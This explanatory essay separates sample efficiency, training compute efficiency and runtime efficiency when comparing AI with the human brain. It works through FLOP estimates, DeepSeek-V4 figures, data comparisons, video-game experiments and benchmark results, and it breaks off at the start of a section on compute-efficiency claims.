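# Sample efficiency, training compute efficiency and runtime efficiency: three ways to compare AI with the human brain

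## Three different questions about how efficient the brain is

Sample efficiency, training compute efficiency and runtime efficiency measure how well a learning system uses its resources. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a particular level of performance, given what it starts with. Training compute efficiency is how little total computation it uses to reach that level. Runtime efficiency is how little computation the finished system needs, per second or per task, to think at a particular level of quality.

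People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the human brain is far more efficient than AI, without distinguishing between efficiency in data, in training computation and in the computation needed to run. On rough present figures, the brain learns from vastly less data than AI and uses something like a tenth of the training computation, but it needs much more computation per second to run. A forecaster who mistakes the data figure for a figure about computation will be wrong by a factor of about 10,000.

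### Training, running, and the unit for both

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, though the likeness is loose. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, and predicts the next token. During training, the network makes these predictions over a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the parameters, without changing them, to produce new text one token at a time.

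Both activities consist of arithmetic, so both can be measured in the same unit, the FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is an amount, like litres, and FLOP/s is a rate, like litres per second. The amounts are large, so it helps to write 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and to speak of orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

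Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Two rules of thumb estimate how much compute a language model uses, without any inside knowledge. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running a model takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token. Training requires this forward pass plus a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 × parameters FLOP per token, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP in total. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each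 token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, both formulas use the number of active parameters, which are the ones a given token uses.

### Why forecasters want a ceiling on software

Progress in AI comes from more computation and from better software. Software here means everything else that helps: algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and scaffolding (ordinary programs that give a model tools and keep its notes). Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory triples its computation while its software becomes twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They assume that software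 supplied half of that growth, so each source contributed a little over threefold a year.

A software intelligence explosion might follow if AI took over the software half. Davidson and Houlden imagine a system called ASARA, which can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Better software then provides more research labour, which produces better software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to software R&D, written r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before, and in the simplest version of the model software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Real software cannot do that, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling, called the effective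 limits, beyond which software can get no more out of fixed hardware, and they make r fall to zero as software approaches it. The distance from today's software to that ceiling is the software headroom, which largely determines how large an explosion could be.

Nobody knows the upper limit on AI software efficiency, but the human brain can do research, which shows that its level of efficiency is possible. Forecasters therefore first estimate how far AI is from the brain's efficiency, then guess how much further software could improve. Davidson and Houlden arrive at an estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond ASARA. However, the distance to the brain depends on whether we compare sample efficiency, training compute efficiency or runtime efficiency.

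### The same performance on both sides

Each comparison becomes a ratio once one fixes a task and a level of performance on it, P.

- Data ratio: the data an AI system needs to reach P, divided by the data a person needs to reach P.
- Training compute ratio: the FLOP an AI system spends on learning until it reaches P, divided by the FLOP a brain spends on learning until it reaches P.
- Runtime ratio: the FLOP/s a trained AI system needs to perform at P as fast as a person does, divided by the FLOP/s the brain needs. One can equally divide the FLOP that each needs for one whole task.

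A ratio above 1 means the brain is more efficient than the AI system.

The performance level P has to be the same in the numerator and the denominator for the ratio to measure efficiency. A small model that can barely form a sentence isn't sample-efficient just because it was trained on little text. Likewise, a pocket calculator isn't runtime-efficient just because it uses almost no computation per second.

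*AI and Efficiency* (OpenAI, 2020) was an early text that separated these measures carefully. It defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the computation needed to train a specific capability. The capability it chose was matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose top five guesses included the true label for 79.1% of the ImageNet photographs. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, reached that accuracy with 44 times less training computation. OpenAI treated sample efficiency and inference efficiency as separate measures, and thought that sample efficiency mattered most where data are scarce and inference efficiency mainly for its economic effects. Another network, ShuffleNet, matched AlexNet with 21 times less computation in training and 18 times less in use, which OpenAI took as a hint that the two might improve at similar rates. But this result covers one architecture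 on one image task, and the old and new networks were similar in design, so it gives little reason to expect training and inference efficiency to agree when AI is compared with a brain.

OpenAI also counted only the final training run, leaving out the failed experiments and the search for a good design. The comparison with the brain makes a similar omission when it counts only lifetime learning, which is what a brain learns between birth and adulthood. This leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's layout and drives over hundreds of millions of years. What evolution left behind is part of the prior, the assumptions and structure that a learner brings to a task before it sees any of the task's data. The phrase "given what it starts with" in the definition of sample efficiency refers to the prior. It matters because a newborn starts with a good deal of built-in structure, while a language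 model starts with random numbers.

### One uncertain rate behind two brain figures

The brain does not perform floating-point operations, so any figure for it in FLOP/s depends on a comparison with computers. Carlsmith, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's performance on tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several approaches, giving most weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. On that basis, he found 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. Overall, he judged that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

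These are estimates of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith points out that this is easier to show than that nothing less would do, and he thought the arguments for lower numbers were on the whole stronger than those for higher ones. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for a lower figure. Carlsmith also assumed as much memory and communication bandwidth as the computation needed, which real machines often lack. With those reservations, 1e15 FLOP/s has become the usual round number.

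To get from there to lifetime learning, forecasters multiply by time. A billion seconds is about 32 years. Eighteen years would be a little over half that, but with a range of four orders of magnitude on the rate, a factor of two hardly matters. So:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The sum counts everything the brain does in those years, asleep or awake, as part of learning. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply the same total. They suppose that developers train ASARA with 1e28 FLOP and estimate that training efficiency could then improve by about 4 orders of magnitude before it matched human learning.

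The brain learns by running and has no separate training phase, so its training compute is its rate of computation multiplied by its age. The runtime and training figures therefore rest on the same estimate. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, lifetime learning also takes a hundred times less compute, and the brain looks better by the same factor on both measures. Only a new view about which brain activity counts as learning could lower one figure without the other.

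AI developers, by contrast, choose the two separately. They decide how many parameters a model will have, which determines how much computation it takes to run, and how many tokens to train it on, which together with the parameters determines how much computation training takes. A fitted formula called a scaling law predicts a model's error from its parameters and its training data. For any amount of training computation, the compute-optimal split between parameters and data is the one that gives the lowest error. A company that expects many customers has good reason to train a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal, since that wastes some computation once but saves some on every token the model produces. An individual brain cannot halve the energy it runs on by learning for longer, though evolution may have faced a trade-off of its own.

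### A worked example

Comparing the three ratios side by side requires a model whose developer has published both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The leading American companies publish neither, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes both. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The model's main training run used 33 trillion tokens.

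The formulas give about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7e24 FLOP, for training, and about 2 × 49 billion, or 9.8e10 FLOP, for each token when the model runs. At 10 tokens a second, the model needs about 1e12 FLOP/s and produces seven or eight words a second, which is faster than people ordinarily talk. The 33 trillion training tokens are about 25 trillion words, compared with roughly 200 million words that a person meets while growing up. Researchers dispute the figure for people, and it leaves out everything a child sees and touches.

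| | Human brain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The model compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for learning | about 2e8 words | about 2.5e13 words | about 120,000 times as much |
| Total computation for learning | about 1e24 FLOP | about 9.7e24 FLOP | about 10 times as much |
| Computation for thinking | about 1e15 FLOP/s | about 1e12 FLOP/s at 10 tokens a second | about a thousandth as much |

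The three answers differ by many orders of magnitude, and only in the last does the model use less than the brain. The same pattern holds for Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*. Its model card lists 42 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, and the same arithmetic gives about 100,000 times as many words as a person, 7 times the brain's training computation and, as with DeepSeek, roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation per second when running.

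The training and runtime rows depend on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, but the data row does not. If the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of his range, the model used about 1,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and it runs at a tenth of the brain's rate. If the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the range, a lifetime of learning takes 1e26 FLOP. The model then used a tenth as much computation to learn as a person does, and it runs at a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate. The uncertainty about the brain is therefore large enough to change whether the model or the person learns with less computation. But anywhere in that range, a model of this size running at this speed uses less computation per second than the brain.

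Larger models narrow the runtime gap but don't close it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At 10 tokens a second, it would need about 2e12 FLOP/s, or about 1/500 of the brain's 1e15. A model would need about 50 trillion active parameters to use as much compute as the brain at that speed.

The formula for runtime compute omits the arithmetic a language model does on the preceding text for each new token, which increases with the length of that text. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* names this growth as one of the two things that decide whether long jobs are practical. Twice the parameters is therefore only a lower bound on the arithmetic for a token late in a long document. The training formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, also omits the fine-tuning and trial-and-error learning that follow the main training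 run. Neither omission is likely to be as large as the thousandfold difference between the brain and the model in the last row.

A per-second figure can also make a system look more efficient than it is if the system takes a very long time over a task. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 100,000 tokens for a problem, it uses about 1e16 FLOP by the simple formula, as much as a brain uses in 10 seconds at 1e15 FLOP/s. A person who solves the same problem in 5 seconds has used less computation than the model, even though the model's rate was a thousand times lower.

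Dividing training compute by the compute used per second of running shows that the brain's figures for learning and thinking only look separate, while the model's really are. For the brain, the result is a billion seconds because the training figure is the running figure multiplied by that time. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 10 tokens a second, it is about 1e13 seconds, so the compute used for training could run one copy of the model for about 300,000 years. The same report describes a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The amount of training data differs by 3% between the two models, while the compute needed to run them differs by a factor of nearly four.

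### What the example cannot measure

The table establishes only that the three measures are different quantities. Its ratios are not proper comparisons of efficiency, because the model and the person are not equal in ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers exam questions in more subjects than any one person has studied. A person can see, walk and handle objects, which a text model can't, and some of the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s goes to those abilities. On a task where the model is weaker, it would need more data and computation to match a person, so the true ratios would be higher than the table's. They would be lower on a task where the model is far ahead.

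Two AI models can be compared at closer to equal performance, though the comparison is still awkward. In DeepSeek's own tests, the untuned version of V4-Flash scored higher on most benchmarks than the untuned version of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek built V3.2 on a 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3e24 FLOP before later additions. V4-Flash took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, about three quarters as much, on roughly twice the data, and it takes about a third as much computation per token to run. V4-Flash may have overtaken V3.2 well before the end of its training. In that case it needed even less training computation to match V3.2, and it's unclear whether it needed more data.

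## Data needed to learn

An exact comparison of sample efficiency uses D(P, T, s), the smallest amount of data a learner starting in state s needs to reach performance level P on task T. The data ratio is the AI system's D divided by the person's. D has a value only for a chosen unit of data, starting state and task. Published estimates of this ratio differ mostly because they use different units, starting states or tasks.

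How much more data AI needs than a person to learn to drive depends heavily on whether the person's earlier experience counts. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but a 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours since birth. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, which at 25 miles an hour is 8 million hours. That is 400,000 times the teenager's hours of practice, or about 90 times the teenager's waking hours.

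Patel includes the teenager's 16 years of life and still estimates that Waymo and Tesla use 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which amounts to about 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours and would support his estimate. Waymo's road miles would not. Waymo also trains on billions of miles of simulated driving, but whether those miles count as data depends on the unit used to measure it.

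### Words a person meets and words a model trains on

The best-known comparison is about language. Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold. That is the top of the range his figures imply, since the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion.

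*Headroom for AI development*, an essay on the machine-learning blog Hunch.net, reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It assumes that a child receives one language token per second, averaged over day and night, which comes to nearly 600 million by age 18. That is two or three times Patel's figure. The essay puts the gap to GPT-4 at about four orders of magnitude, though its figures for GPT-4's training data are speculative. Counted in words, then, the gap is four to five orders of magnitude, too large to be explained by any plausible error in estimates of how much children hear.

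The comparison still depends on the task. For grammar, adulthood is a late point at which to measure how much language a person has heard, since several studies find that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five. By then they have heard about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Adults are also an imperfect comparison for general knowledge, because some of a model's trillions of training tokens give it a breadth of knowledge that no adult has.

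### What the eyes take in

The ratio is very different if what a child sees also counts as data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the amount of this visual data in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 1.15e15 bytes. A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2e13 bytes, so by this estimate the four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

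Some of LeCun's inputs overstate how much visual data a child receives. In 2006, Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so a second eye adds perhaps 20% to the total rather than doubling it. With both corrections, the child receives about 1.2e7 bits of visual information a second, or 2.4e15 bits over the 2e8 seconds they are awake before turning 12.

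The text estimate also needs updating, because the largest openly described corpora now contain about 40 trillion tokens. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, or 4 bits per token, so such a corpus holds about 1.6e14 bits. The 12-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much. Counting the 16 bits that a computer typically uses to store a token, instead of the 4 bits of information in it, reduces the ratio to about 4.

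Other estimates of sensory input in tokens are lower. Patel thinks everything a person takes in by adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. *Headroom for AI development* starts from the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words and multiplies its estimate for language by a thousand, which gives a trillion tokens by age 31.

| What counts as data | A person's total | A corpus of 40 trillion text tokens, compared with the person |
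|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood (Patel) | about 2e8 tokens | 200,000 times as much |
| Language and the senses by adulthood (Patel) | about 1e10 to a few times 1e11 tokens | roughly 100 to 4,000 times as much |
| Language and the senses by age 31 (*Headroom for AI development*) | about 1e12 tokens | 40 times as much |
| Information leaving the eyes by age 12 | 2.4e15 bits, or 6e14 tokens at 4 bits each | a fifteenth as much |

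The ratio changes by a factor of three million from the top row to the bottom, although the child and the corpus stay the same. The bottom row probably overstates how much a child has to learn from. The retina compresses the image before it leaves the eye, but it cannot remove the repetition from one minute to the next, and a child may look at the same kitchen for an hour. *Headroom for AI development* cites a much lower estimate, that people consciously process only about 10 bits a second. Over the same 2e8 seconds, that comes to 2e9 bits, or one 80,000th of the corpus, which is about the same gap as the word count gives.

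People who grow up blind or deaf help in choosing between the rows. Blind people receive none of the stream in the bottom row, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also reach full general intelligence, though they take in fewer words than the 200 million in the top row, because a child has to be looking to take in a signed word. Patel concludes that people's intelligence does not come from the billions of sensory tokens.

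That seems right for sight. If learning to think depended mostly on data from the optic nerve, blindness from birth would severely impair thinking, and it doesn't. The argument is weaker for the senses as a whole. A blind child still hears, touches, moves about and learns what happens when she drops a cup, and estimates of the other senses' share of all sensory data run from under 1% to about half. So the case shows that no particular channel is essential, but a child may still need some rich stream of experience to give words their meaning, which a model trained only on text lacks. If so, the relevant row of the table is one of the middle two, and the gap is a factor of somewhere between tens and thousands.

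### What evolution could have handed down

Counting data from birth also leaves out evolution, which biases the comparison against the network if evolution is a kind of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of any such training. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so at two bits per pair it fits in 0.8 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, 2,000 times as much. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes by counting a byte per base pair, but the smaller figure strengthens his argument.

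The essay on Hunch.net further lowers the limit on how much of the brain's design the genome can hold. About a third of human proteins work mainly in the brain, which suggests a limit of 2 billion bits at most. The limit for language alone is much lower. Humans and chimpanzees differ at some 35 million base pairs after roughly 10 million years apart, and half of those changes happened on the human side. If language evolved over the last million years, about 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, were available for it.

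So nobody is born with anything like a trained network's parameters. The genome's size limits how much a newborn can know about the world, but it doesn't similarly limit how much data that knowledge saves. A rule as short as "things that look alike behave alike" can save a great deal of data, because a learner without it has to discover separately that each ladder can be climbed. Patel grants something close to this when he suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the quantities that a learner tries to make small. On that view, the gap is real and evolution still explains a large part of it. People inherit a compact way of learning, which belongs in the starting state s.

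### Taking away what people already know

Researchers can measure how much a learner's starting state helps, at least in a video game. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink blob. They also made versions that looked different but played identically, and gave each version to 120 people online without explaining the goal. On average, players of the original took 1.8 minutes and died 3.3 times.

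Replacing the objects with plain coloured blocks raised the time to 4.3 minutes. Swapping the objects' apparent meanings, with ice cream in place of spikes, raised it to 6.1. People did worse when extra blocks hid which things were objects (7.7 minutes) or when every ladder and platform had its own texture (7.6). When the researchers removed all of these cues together, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay, and many who finished said they could only do it by memorising the level.

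An elevenfold slowdown is large, but the gap in data between people and AI was larger. In a simpler game from the same study, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, or 6,500 without the familiar pictures. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward, needed about 4 million either way. Removing the pictures reduced the ratio of agent to human key presses from about 1,300 to about 600 because people did worse. The ratio for the 20-minute version is unknown because that game was too large for the agents of the time to solve.

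The players still knew that things fall, that the left key moves you left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keyboard controls, even they struggled to finish their game, despite hundreds of rounds of practice on an earlier version. The agent's results on a smaller game are relevant to the genome. It did as well when keys no longer looked like keys, but needed nearly twice as many moves once similar things stopped looking similar. Its network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters everywhere in the image. This design built in the similarity rule with a few lines of code and had been saving the agent millions of moves.

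The reverse experiment is to give a machine some of the prior knowledge people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, named EMPA. It starts with built-in concepts of objects, agents, goals and collisions, infers the rules of a game, and seeks out contacts between objects whose results it can't yet predict. The study compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using a measure of learning efficiency that rewards both finishing more levels and taking fewer steps. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent without these built-in concepts, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

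EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, and it searched for rules in a version of the language the games were written in. Children have no such advantage in the real world. The result shows that knowledge supplied in advance can reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more, so a large ratio between the data used by an untrained network and by a person is weak evidence about which has the better learning algorithm.

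### Two hours of Atari

Better algorithms also reduce the data needed, even when an agent starts with no prior training. In the Atari 100k test, an agent gets 100,000 decisions, about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 old video games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human reference score is 1. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 for an agent that learns to predict how the game will respond and uses those predictions to test moves before making them. The agent also revisits old experience with its newer, better predictions.

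The EfficientZero V2 paper calls this superhuman, and the agent does beat the human score on the median game. The mean is less informative, because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, contribute about 1.0 of the 2.4. The agent beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On 9 games, including Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Private Eye, the human score is higher than that of every agent in the paper's table, sometimes by a very large margin. In Private Eye, the human score is almost 70,000 and EfficientZero V2's is about 100. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the agent does no better than random play.

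Most of those 9 games reward the player rarely or require exploring a large maze, so it helps to know beforehand what might be worth looking for. The agent beats people mostly in fast games that reward good reactions every few seconds. With two hours of data, deep learning is therefore more sample-efficient than people on some games and far less so on others, and a single figure for "Atari" doesn't show this difference.

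Even the "two hours" figure depends on what is counted. It covers play in the real game but leaves out the agent's imagined moves and its repeated learning from old moves, both of which use computation (a section below covers the trade between data and computation). For a robot that breaks when it falls, only real experience is scarce, so this way of counting makes sense. A measure of how much practice of any kind the agent needs would have to include the imagined play as well.

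### The data for one more skill

The comparisons so far have mostly concerned total data, which is everything a learner takes in from its first moment. Marginal data is what a learner needs for one more skill once it has a broad education. In the notation above, the starting state s is now an educated adult or a fully pretrained model. Comparing marginal data is fairer in one respect, because both sides start with rich knowledge and the argument about evolution no longer applies.

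Patel thinks the gap remains here, and that this answers people who say models need trillions of tokens to catch up with evolution. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but he writes that AI companies need at least hundreds of human experts for each skill to produce worked examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements from the data suppliers Mercor and Surge, including some for people who turn old documents into tidy Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, has the model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

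This is good evidence of what AI companies buy, but weaker evidence about D, the smallest amount of data that would be enough. A company with millions of customers wants its model to tidy every kind of Word file reliably, and extra examples cost it little compared with its revenue. The comparison also doesn't hold performance fixed, because the new employee doesn't have to handle every law firm's formatting habits.

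Language models are already quick at one kind of marginal learning. After reading the manual for an unfamiliar programming library once, a good model can often write working code. It needs only a few thousand tokens, about as much text as a programmer would need. But reading the manual does not change the model's parameters, so the skill is lost when the conversation ends unless someone supplies the manual again. Patel's claim is about skills that last. For those, the best reading of his evidence is that the gap between models and people is large and that nobody has a good estimate of its size.

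### Whether AI is becoming more sample-efficient

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and he credits most of the progress to more and better data. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests part of this claim by having entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that a child might hear. The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Individual people score about 0.9, and a majority vote of people scores 0.96.

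Bazin and colleagues collected the best results from the first three rounds of the competition. Trained on 10 million words, a model from before the competition scores 0.73, the 2023 winner 0.80, and the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, 0.81. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scores 0.86. The 2025 winners did not beat GPT-BERT on this test. Scores rose quickly at first but have nearly stopped improving, and they are still below the human level.

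Those word counts make the models look more sample-efficient than they are, because entrants may train on the same text many times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, and the organisers only introduced the limit of ten passes in 2025. Models also do worse on harder grammar. On PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions that children learn despite rarely hearing them, a model trained on 10 million words scores 0.65 and barely beats chance at forming questions. The same kind of model fails in much the same way when trained on 50 million words.

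Even so, the gap on BLiMP looks far smaller than the headline multiple of 100,000. GPT-BERT gained five points from a tenfold increase in words. If the next tenfold increase brought about the same gain, it would reach the individual human score at roughly a billion words, 20 times the 50 million that a five-year-old has heard. Gains usually shrink near the top of a test, so the true multiple could well be in the hundreds. That would still be far below 100,000, which suggests that most of a frontier model's training text goes toward learning things other than basic grammar. The 2026 round keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

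At larger scales, researchers have found ways to get more from a fixed collection of text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then mixed its output into the training data. Their models, with 3 and 6 billion parameters, gained up to about 60% of what they would have gained from 20 times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on patterns from simple grid-based simulations before it saw any language. Starting with 160 million tokens of these patterns helped the network reach a given level of language performance 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. These gains are useful but small compared with the difference of several orders of magnitude between the amounts of data that language models and people learn from.

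Marginal efficiency seems to be improving much faster, at least on the one test that measures it against people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of puzzle games without instructions, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, which the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency.

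For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions the human took by the number the AI system took, then squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. The official tests stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes, but restarting a level does, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes.

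The human baseline comes from members of the public playing for the first time. Ten people try each game, and the foundation bases each level's figure on the middle finisher, or on the slower of the middle two if an even number finish. Two rules favour the human players. People who fail a level are left out of its baseline, and a game enters the test only if at least two of the ten solve all of it. The designers also use only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Dubey and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would do well on games selected this way.

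When the test appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Finishing every level just within the limit would have earned 4%, so that model must have left most levels unfinished. Scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's model in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). If GPT-6 Astra finished every level at an even pace, 62.7% would mean it took about a quarter more actions than the human baseline. With software that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory of the game, it scored 99.9%, which is level with people.

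Scores are lower in the foundation's public competition, where programs run without internet access for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on hidden games.

GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person does, or slightly more. It may think far longer about each move, but thinking time doesn't count in this comparison. It may also have practised on similar games, since the foundation suspects that training data for recent models included a great deal of material resembling its two earlier tests. Such training would better prepare the model for the test but increase the total data used, so total and marginal efficiency can move in opposite directions. Patel's claim about the marginal gap does not hold for short games with simple rules. It remains open for skills like a lawyer's or a programmer's,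 because no test counts the examples that both people and models need to learn them.

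## Total computation spent on learning

Training compute efficiency depends on how much computation a learner does on its data. For EfficientZero V2, this includes its repeated passes over its two hours of Atari. In the notation used for data, C(P, T, s) is the minimum number of FLOP a learner needs to get from starting state s to performance P on task T.

Choosing a unit is easier for computation than for data, because a FLOP is the same whether a network uses it on text or video. Forecasters disagree about which computation to include and about which AI system, if any, performs as well as a person.

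### What a fair count includes

Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. Epoch AI follows this convention in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but adds that OpenAI probably used more total computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a chip that does 4e14 useful FLOP/s costs $2 an hour, $9 billion buys about 6e27 FLOP. That is more than ten times the compute of the largest final run Epoch knows of, though the spending covers work on many models.

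The total should include reinforcement learning, because the model is still learning. It writes attempts at a problem and then trains on them, so each token takes 2 × parameters FLOP to write and 6 × parameters FLOP to train on. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote and learned from a trillion tokens, that would add 4e23 FLOP, or 4% of its main run. American companies rarely publish enough to calculate this for their models, and some may use a much larger share of their computation for reinforcement learning.

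Synthetic data is harder to account for. In distillation, a large model, called the teacher, produces examples that a smaller model learns from. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the computation that BERT had needed. Counting BERT's training as well brings the total to 103%, which eliminates the saving. Most published figures leave out the teacher's training, just as estimates for people leave out what their schoolteachers had to learn. But forecasts about the best models have to account for the teacher's computation, because a frontier model has no better model to copy.

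The human counterpart of the failed experiments is evolution. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 1e41 FLOP. If that computation counts as part of human learning, people are far less efficient learners than AI. It makes sense to compare a final training run with one human lifetime, or the AI industry's whole research effort with evolution, but not to mix the two pairings. The first pairing is the useful one for estimating software headroom, which depends on how little computation a good algorithm needs once somebody has found it.

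A company also has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, while every child has to learn from the beginning. A training run of 5e26 FLOP uses as much computation as 500 human upbringings at 1e24 FLOP each. Spread over 500 copies, that is the same amount per copy as for one person, and over 500,000 copies it is a thousandth as much. Even if a model needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person, running 100,000 copies would bring the amount per copy down to the human level, although the copies would all share the same education, while 100,000 people would each have had a different one. The ratios below leave out this effect because it changes the price of AI labour but doesn't bring the efficiency of the learning algorithm any closer to the brain's.

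### One calculation behind two claims

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans" in terms of computation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the same gap, about 5 orders of magnitude, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* MacAskill is an author of both texts, and the two figures come from the same calculation, so they are not independent estimates.

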